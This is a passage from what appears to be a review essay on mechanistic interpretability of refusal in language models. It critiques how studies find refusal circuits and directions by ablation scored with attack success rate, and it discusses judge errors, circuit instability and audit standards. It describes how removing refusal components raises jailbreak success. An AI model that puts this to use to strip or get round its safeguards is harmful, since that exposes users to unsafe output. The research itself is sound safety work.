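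The result depends on the threshold for the initial reduction more than Siu and colleagues acknowledge. They report that ASR stays within about five points whichever thresholds they use. But with a looser threshold for that step, ASR fell from 92.4% to 74.0% in Phi-4 Mini, from 89.3% to 69.1% in Qwen3 4B and from 85.9% to 72.7% in Mistral Small 3.2.

### When ASR both selects and validates

Selecting components for their high ASR and then citing that ASR as evidence of having found the refusal mechanism can be circular, because the selected set may have scored well partly by luck. Siu and colleagues tested roughly 350 to 450 candidate sets per model on the same 463 prompts. If 400 sets all had a true ASR of 90% and each were tested on a separate sample of 463 prompts, the best would score about 4 points too high by chance. Using the same prompts for every set makes this inflation smaller,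 and testing the selected set on new prompts removes it.

Siu and colleagues did report their final results on 512 other prompts. They had already used those prompts to choose the layer, but this leak is probably small, and it also raised the baseline they compared the pruned sets against.

The judge is a more serious problem, because new prompts don't correct its errors. Llama Guard 3 scored every step, and Dang and Ngo found that it counted almost all collapsed answers as harmful. Altering a component unrelated to refusal might garble 10% of answers that would otherwise have been refusals. If the judge counts those answers as harmful, leaving the component out lowers ASR by 10 points. The search therefore keeps it as part of the "refusal mechanism", and the same judge confirms the choice on new prompts. Siu and colleagues used activations in the first stage partly to avoid this kind of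 inflation, and their example answers are fluent, but neither shows whether such inflation affected the later pruning.

A test can measure the same behaviour that the search optimised for, even with new prompts and a perfect judge. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in three base models. They optimised a mask over MLP neurons so that the chosen neurons would produce refusals and the rest of the model would produce harmful answers. Each resulting circuit contained less than 1% of the neurons. On harmful requests from another dataset, the circuits refused 100% of the time, and the models without them never refused.

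Yu and colleagues call these circuits functionally complete. But the base version of Mistral 7B refused only 15.6% of the same requests, so a circuit that refuses all of them doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. The optimisation may have combined parts that the model uses differently into a circuit that refuses any request. Giving the isolated circuit harmless requests would help to test this.

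Ablating the circuit in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B raised the attack success rate from 32.7% to 88.7%, and ablating an equal share of random neurons raised it much less. This control supports the claim that the effect depends on which neurons are ablated. It doesn't show that the model ordinarily refuses through the chosen neurons, because the optimisation that selected them rewarded harmful answers from the model with those neurons removed.

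Using separate prompts, judges and behaviours for each step would address all three kinds of circularity. A team could choose the layer by first-token log-odds on one set of requests, prune by ASR on a second, and have people or a different kind of judge score full answers on a third. The last step should also test something the search didn't reward, such as whether the isolated circuit answers harmless requests normally. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu come closest. They used separate prompts to extract the direction, validate it, score edges, select circuits and test behaviour, and switched from log-odds to labels on full answers at the end. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), by contrast, uses the same 256 pairs of prompts for every patching step, from choosing layers to measuring the final effects of components. *SafeSeek* (2026) tests each circuit and its complement on data similar to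 the data used to find the circuit, with metrics such as ASR.

### Whether a second search finds the same circuit

A circuit can work on new prompts even though a search based on those prompts would have found a different one. The interval around the 39-point difference leaves this out, because it comes from resampling the test prompts while keeping both circuits fixed. The table gives the overlap between circuits, again as shared parts divided by all parts in either. Yu and colleagues and Siu and colleagues studied refusal. The other two studies tested only toy tasks, in which a small model continues a simple sentence or sequence:

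| Study | Behaviour | What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Refusal | Independent run of the search | 0.26 |
| Siu and colleagues | Refusal | Random choice between tied components | 0.66–0.88 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Three toy tasks | Resampled examples | 0.56 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Two toy tasks | Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Copying a sequence | New tokens of similar frequency | 0.39–0.80 |

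The rows aren't directly comparable, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the share of components in each set. For Phi-4 Mini, two random sets of 11 components out of 29 would overlap by about 0.23. Two random sets containing 0.75% of a model's neurons would overlap by about 0.004. Yu and colleagues' 0.26 is therefore far above chance, even though it means two circuits of equal size share only about 41% of their neurons.

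Méloux and colleagues explain why searches disagree by treating each edge's score as an estimate that varies with the sample. On one task in GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of every edge on every prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Pruning then keeps or drops each edge based on its score, so a small change in scores can move many edges across the cut-off. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets overlap by more than 0.8 on average.

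Some of their most striking differences involve circuits that barely worked. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model, changing the search settings on one task gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, whose overlap with a typical circuit was as low as 0.07. But these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of examples. Their disagreement with each other shows that the search is unreliable, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has several working mechanisms.

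Wording can also affect which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the variation between samples with a better scoring formula, but circuits still differed between sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another. Averaging scores over all the templates would hide these differences.

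Wu and colleagues argue that interventions on refusal circuits may likewise be unreliable with unfamiliar templates, but they tested only toy tasks. A refusal circuit found using only requests phrased as commands may be specific to refusing commands. Researchers would have to test whether questions or role play lead to the same circuit, as well as how wording affects refusal itself. Of the three studies that traced refusal, none reports repeating its search on a new set of requests.

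### Different circuits, one mechanism?

One reply to this instability is that the circuits differ only in unimportant details. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best evidence for this view. They extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. Circuits for different frequency ranges had somewhat different edges, but the edges found for only one range improved copying in other ranges 81–97% as much as in their own, which suggests they were not very specialised. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

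They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The tests told the resulting circuits apart. The earlier result therefore isn't just a failure to detect specialised mechanisms, although the tests could have missed very small differences.

How well a circuit seems to work also depends on the level of detail at which it is defined. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one chosen connection, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Much of a circuit's apparent success can therefore come from connections that the search rejected. Siu and colleagues intervened on whole components, so their results support claims about those components but not about particular connections between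 them.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion from GPT-2 small on one task, predicting the name that should finish a sentence. Mahale planned 15,840 combinations of defensible analytic choices in advance, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

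When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two analyses gave different statements 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The search therefore gives more consistent results than random selection on average, but the difference depends on circuit size. Discovered circuits with up to 200 edges disagreed less often than random ones. Those with between 500 and 2,000 edges disagreed more often, because large random circuits touch nearly every component and so tend to produce the same statement.

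Mahale also tested whether the circuits are interchangeable by checking whether they were right on the same examples. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, barely above the agreement expected by chance. This is weaker evidence against a single shared mechanism than it seems, because some of the circuits worked poorly. A third had only 10 edges, and the least accurate sizes were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give, and circuits that guess agree only by chance. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the most accurate sizes, which were right about 95% of the time, but there it depends on a few errors, which could come from missing edges in otherwise similar mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that nearly all worked well, so both sets of results can be true.

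### Behaviour may not be enough to pick a circuit

The other reply is that the circuits do differ and the test is at fault. Perhaps success at a behaviour is so easy to achieve that it can't identify one circuit. Siu and colleagues' pruning shows how this happens with ASR. They treated two components as tied if the changes in ASR from omitting each one were within half a percentage point of each other, or about two answers out of 463. Ties occurred at 55–73% of the pruning steps. When they broke ties at random, the resulting sets for Phi-4 Mini shared eight components, and nine others appeared in only some sets. Yet within each model, ASR on the test prompts varied by no more than 2.8 points across sets.

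The two replies are compatible. The eight constant components may be the mechanism and the other nine may be interchangeable, or ASR may be unable to detect a difference in what the nine do. Testing more prompts would separate some components with tied scores, but not those that have the same effect on ASR in different ways.

Yu and colleagues take the low overlap between their circuits as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), by contrast, reports that ablating 1% of the most important components of a safety circuit cut Llama 3's safety rate under a jailbreak from 75% to 2%, and concludes that the circuit is not redundant. Yu and colleagues' own ablations also fit redundancy poorly. If several circuits could each produce refusal, ablating one should leave the others working, but refusal fell to between 0% and 0.6%. The neurons that the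 circuits share may therefore be indispensable and the rest replaceable.

Ablating only the shared neurons, and then only the others, would test this. *CIRCUS* (2026) offers a way to sort them by counting how often each edge appears across many reasonable search settings, but has tried this only on short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Requiring an edge to appear every time may be too strict. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy, far less than the edges common to most conditions. *Certified Circuits* reports overlaps above 0.95 between random seeds in image-recognition models, but stability isn't enough by itself, because a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

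A team could repeat the circuit search on ten separate samples of requests with different wordings and types of harm, then test every circuit on every sample. It should compare the answers request by request, since circuits with equal refusal rates can fail on different requests. If the circuits refuse the same requests, and copying activations between them leaves the answers unchanged, the better explanation is a single mechanism described at a coarser level. If each circuit works mainly on the kind of request that produced it, the team has found several mechanisms that a pooled ASR would not have distinguished.

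## Competing views on what a behavioural effect proves

Suppose the judge is accurate, the requests are representative, and disabling a part of the model raises ASR far more than disabling matched controls. Researchers would still disagree about what this shows. Some think only behaviour in many realistic settings can reveal what a part does. Others accept only the measured effect unless the researcher states further assumptions. Some want internal evidence to count as a way of evaluating models in its own right, and others are content with any explanation that gives them control.

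### Behaviour in realistic settings

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. A typical study trains a probe to separate true sentences from false ones and treats its success as evidence of something like belief. Friedman and Duede object that this does not rule out other explanations, such as acceptance. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without believing in it. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief should change only with the evidence, so varying the stakes can distinguish them. A probe trained on one set of sentences is too coarse to make this distinction.

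A 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues describes a parallel case. Weakly electric fish locate objects by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Researchers first studied the fish using signals that covered the whole body. They learned that prey causes narrow, local signals only when they observed fish catching prey, and applying such signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. The comparison with the Llama-2 results is fair, because if Arditi and colleagues had tested only without a system prompt, they would have missed whatever keeps the altered model safe when the default prompt is present.

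Friedman and Duede list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available, and the earlier conversation. They also ask for what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. For head H, that means a test in which a large rise in attack success rate would be very unlikely if H did not produce refusal.

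Advocates of severe behavioural tests concede that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, so knowledge will accumulate slowly. A more serious limit is that their successful examples concern only behaviour, such as the finding that models' stated opinions and choices of action shift as they read and converse more. That finding can be established without identifying a mechanism. A claim about a particular attention head is a claim about mechanism, and testing behaviour in more realistic settings cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same answers in all of them. Severe tests can also examine a model's internals. Comparing an ablation with a matched random control is one such test, if ablating the wrong part would almost certainly fail it.

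*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) takes a milder position. It accepts that mechanistic analysis can support strong causal claims within a system, but says these findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings. It suggests using behavioural tests to find a pattern and mechanistic work to explain it. It also recommends tests that distinguish between strategies that produce the same score, which ASR alone does not do.

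### Effects and the assumptions behind them

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, who wrote *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using a ladder of three kinds of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Refusal is their worked example:

| Question | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable there | Whether the layer computes refusal |
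| Intervention | Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one jailbroken request, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on other requests |

A rise in ASR after an ablation and a rise in refusals after adding a steering vector are both evidence of the second kind. Before concluding that the model itself uses the vector as a variable, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on new kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines predictably with other interventions.

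Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual matter, because it concerns what a particular output would have been without a given part of the model. In medicine nobody can observe this, since the same patient can't both take a drug and not take it. With a language model, a researcher can run the same request twice with the same random seed, once with the part working and once without, and compare the answers. It is harder to decide what "without the part" means, because different kinds of ablation can give different results. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask researchers to specify what stays fixed.

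A pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims found that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how the researchers interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which may only be conventions of the field, so they call the gaps between claims and evidence potential. Arditi and colleagues use one of these verbs, "mediated", in their paper's title.

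Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state the unstated assumptions behind their causal claims. Activation patching, for example, supports a causal claim about a circuit only if the chosen parts account for every route to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the metric reflects the property of interest. These assumptions can fail, and Lin and Liu cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching an apparently correct direction changed behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

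Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind causal claims. Five used a validation score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as causal support without stating what else had to be true. Three others did so with caveats, and the two that distinguished validation scores from causal support were both critiques of existing methods. One person classified the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so the audit can't show how common the problem is.

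In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders counted 19 or 26 that substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how the authors resolved the coders' disagreements. As in the smaller audit, they found no paper with a dedicated section, but they read only abstracts and publication details, where a section in the main text would not appear. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence that these sections are missing, even though it had only one coder. Lin and Liu say that their argument doesn't depend on the counts, and they are right, because a causal conclusion needs its assumptions however many papers omit them.

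### Internal evidence as a form of evaluation

Two models can behave the same way through different mechanisms, as the relay and sum models showed. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that this is a reason to evaluate mechanisms as well as outputs. One model may reach a high score by sound reasoning and another by a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues define a purely behavioural study as one that examines inputs and outputs on a finite test set. Two models can agree on that whole set and still differ outside it.

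*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares a model that had a schema, a description of the available data fields, with a baseline that did not. The baseline lacked the intended algorithm but still got 93.5% of field names right. The two models differed by 5 percentage points in standard accuracy and by 17 points on a test of their internal processing, which the schema model passed 76% of the time and the baseline 59%. The wider gap is suggestive, but a harder test can widen a gap just by moving both scores further below 100%. And if the baseline did lack the algorithm, its 59% pass rate means that it often passed the internal test when it should have failed.

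Lee and colleagues don't think current methods are ready for this role. They want claims that a test could disprove, that hold up when others repeat the work under changed conditions, and that predict new behaviour. Their example is a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men, and only sentences that break the pattern can show which. Arditi and colleagues' data had the same problem, because refusal and harm occurred together in it.

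Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none clearly meets all of them. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. In one case they cite, a refusal feature found in a model's activations on chat-formatted text did not generalise to the same model's activations on ordinary web text. The ratings don't include ablation or circuit discovery as separate families.

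*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that internal evidence might distinguish models that behave identically under testing, but researchers don't yet know which internal features indicate robust alignment and which reflect superficial habits. Finding out would require comparing the features with behaviour in new settings, so the credibility of internal evaluation must at first depend on behavioural tests. Once a feature has correctly predicted several surprising failures, however, it would be reasonable to treat it as evidence before the next failure occurs.

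### Control as the standard

The practical view sets a lower standard for an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to resist jailbreaks may care only whether a change works. Joshi and colleagues attribute the best version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend judging methods by behaviour on proxy tasks, chosen so that success on them would advance a real goal. This guards against relying on measures such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations, which can look good even when researchers have learned little about the model.

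Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy justifies a broader conclusion only if the proxy rules out explanations that would pass it but fail at the real goal. A pragmatist could accept this and choose better proxies. The pragmatist view is harder to defend if it treats control as evidence of a mechanism's location. If control were good evidence of this, interventions should work best where other methods locate the mechanism.

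Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for factual knowledge in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They used 652 facts that the model knew, such as the country in which a university is located. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, which made the model lose the answer, and then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more of the correct answer's probability returned, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry. Separately, they edited one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer, and measured

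edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, their correlation across facts was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the location measure raised this to only 94.8%.

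Those last figures overstate the case, because edits worked at almost every layer tested. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other tested layers except the last. Success varied little among those layers, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects poor results at the last one. But Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods to try erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. In these tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for the location measure to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

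They conclude that locating a fact and finding the best place to change it are different questions. An edit at one layer may override information that the model normally carries at another. The location results could be correct but useless for choosing where to edit, and a successful edit could be weak evidence of where the fact was. The study covered short factual statements in two older models, so it doesn't show that refusal works the same way. A comparable experiment would measure, for each request, how much refusal returns when researchers restore a layer's activations and how much ASR rises when they ablate that layer.

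*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* strengthens the worry by describing a case in which the evidence from editing looks strong but the localisation clearly fails. The paper adapts alignment training to find the best possible edit at a chosen location.

### Circuit-guided choices and matched baselines

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) use their CircuitKIT software to test whether circuits help people change models. Their fine-tuning experiment shows why a pragmatist needs controls too. They updated only the 30% of a Llama 3.2 3B model's parameters that a circuit marked as important for answering yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7% with the best circuit, but it also rose to 66.7% when they updated a random 30%. Without that control, the circuit could have been credited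 with the whole 28-point gain. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the average difference between circuit-guided and random choices was −0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Pruning gave a different result. When Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the model's structure, the accuracy it kept depended heavily on how they chose what to remove. The best circuit-based method kept 98.6% of the original accuracy, while random removal kept 51.9%. Another circuit-based method kept only 50.2%, and a standard method that uses no circuit did best, at 102.7%. Across ten selection methods, faithfulness under patching had a correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy kept, so circuits that were better explanations by this measure tended to preserve less accuracy when used for pruning. This correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and its sign changed on other tasks.

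Researchers searched for a refusal circuit in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When they patched the rest of the model towards its activations on harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal score between harmful and harmless requests. When they set the rest to zero, the score fell below its level for harmless requests, giving a faithfulness of −261%. The same circuit seems to preserve refusal or reverse it, depending on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. Setting 30% of the components to zero may have broken the model, and the score measures a preference between refusing and complying rather than the harmfulness of a written answer. Even so, someone who wanted to compress this model while keeping its refusals would be unwise to rely on the 85% figure.

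### Where the positions differ on refusal

All sides in this debate can accept a narrow claim, such as that removing a direction from Llama-3 8B greatly increased the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe. They would also agree that the claim is more useful if it holds in tests that were not used to find the direction.

They would disagree about how to treat two directions with nearly equal ASRs, such as the difference in means and Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised direction. A pragmatist who wanted to disable refusal for research would choose the optimised one, because it lowered TruthfulQA scores less, and would not investigate further. Joshi and colleagues would treat the two as indistinguishable by ASR and make no claim about which one the model uses. Lee and colleagues would have reason to look for an internal test that distinguishes them, and Friedman and Duede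 would look for a setting in which removing one changes behaviour differently from removing the other. These last two searches could easily become the same experiment, since an internal difference that matters should predict a behavioural difference in some setting.

These views divide differently over Huang and colleagues' retrained models, in which refusal seemed to depend less on a few heads. On Lee and colleagues' view, that change could count as a safety improvement even before anyone tried a jailbreak. On Friedman and Duede's approach, or a pragmatist's, the lower success rates of actual jailbreaks would matter more. Lin and Liu would want Huang and colleagues to state their assumption that the ranking still finds the important heads after retraining. This demand seems the most pressing here, because the internal explanation depends on that assumption, though the jailbreak results don't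 depend on the explanation.

### What an audit would ask of an ablation claim

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to develop shared guidelines for checking such claims. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found both partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. The platform doesn't yet have users, and the guidelines they print are examples for discussion. Applied to the ablation of a refusal direction, these examples would require researchers to:

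- test new requests, altered versions of the requests, and several different sources of prompts, and report how much the result varies;
- use random or complete samples instead of favourable examples, and publish the cases in which the ablation failed;
- run the method on a null baseline, for instance by shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels before computing the direction, and confirm that the effect disappears;
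- test necessity and sufficiency by intervention.

Directions computed from shuffled labels should go through the same selection process as the direction computed from the real labels, as should random control directions. If the best shuffled-label direction raised the attack success rate just as much as the real one, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests would have contributed nothing to the effect.

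For circuits, Lan and colleagues add a minimality condition, which requires that removing any component make the circuit match the full model less closely. This works badly when components are redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce refusal, a circuit containing both fails the condition because it still works without one of them. A circuit containing only one of the heads would pass, but it would not describe the redundancy. Such cases are a good reason to insist, as Lan and colleagues do, that guidelines should set minimal requirements and never serve as a definitive checklist.

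Lin and Liu would instead require a five-step disclosure for the same claim. Authors would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number its assumptions in the main text. They would then test each core assumption or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if that assumption fails. The team studying head H would have to declare, among other things, its assumption that the ablation causes no spoofing. It would also have to say in advance how far it would weaken its claim about H if a gentler ablation raised ASR less.
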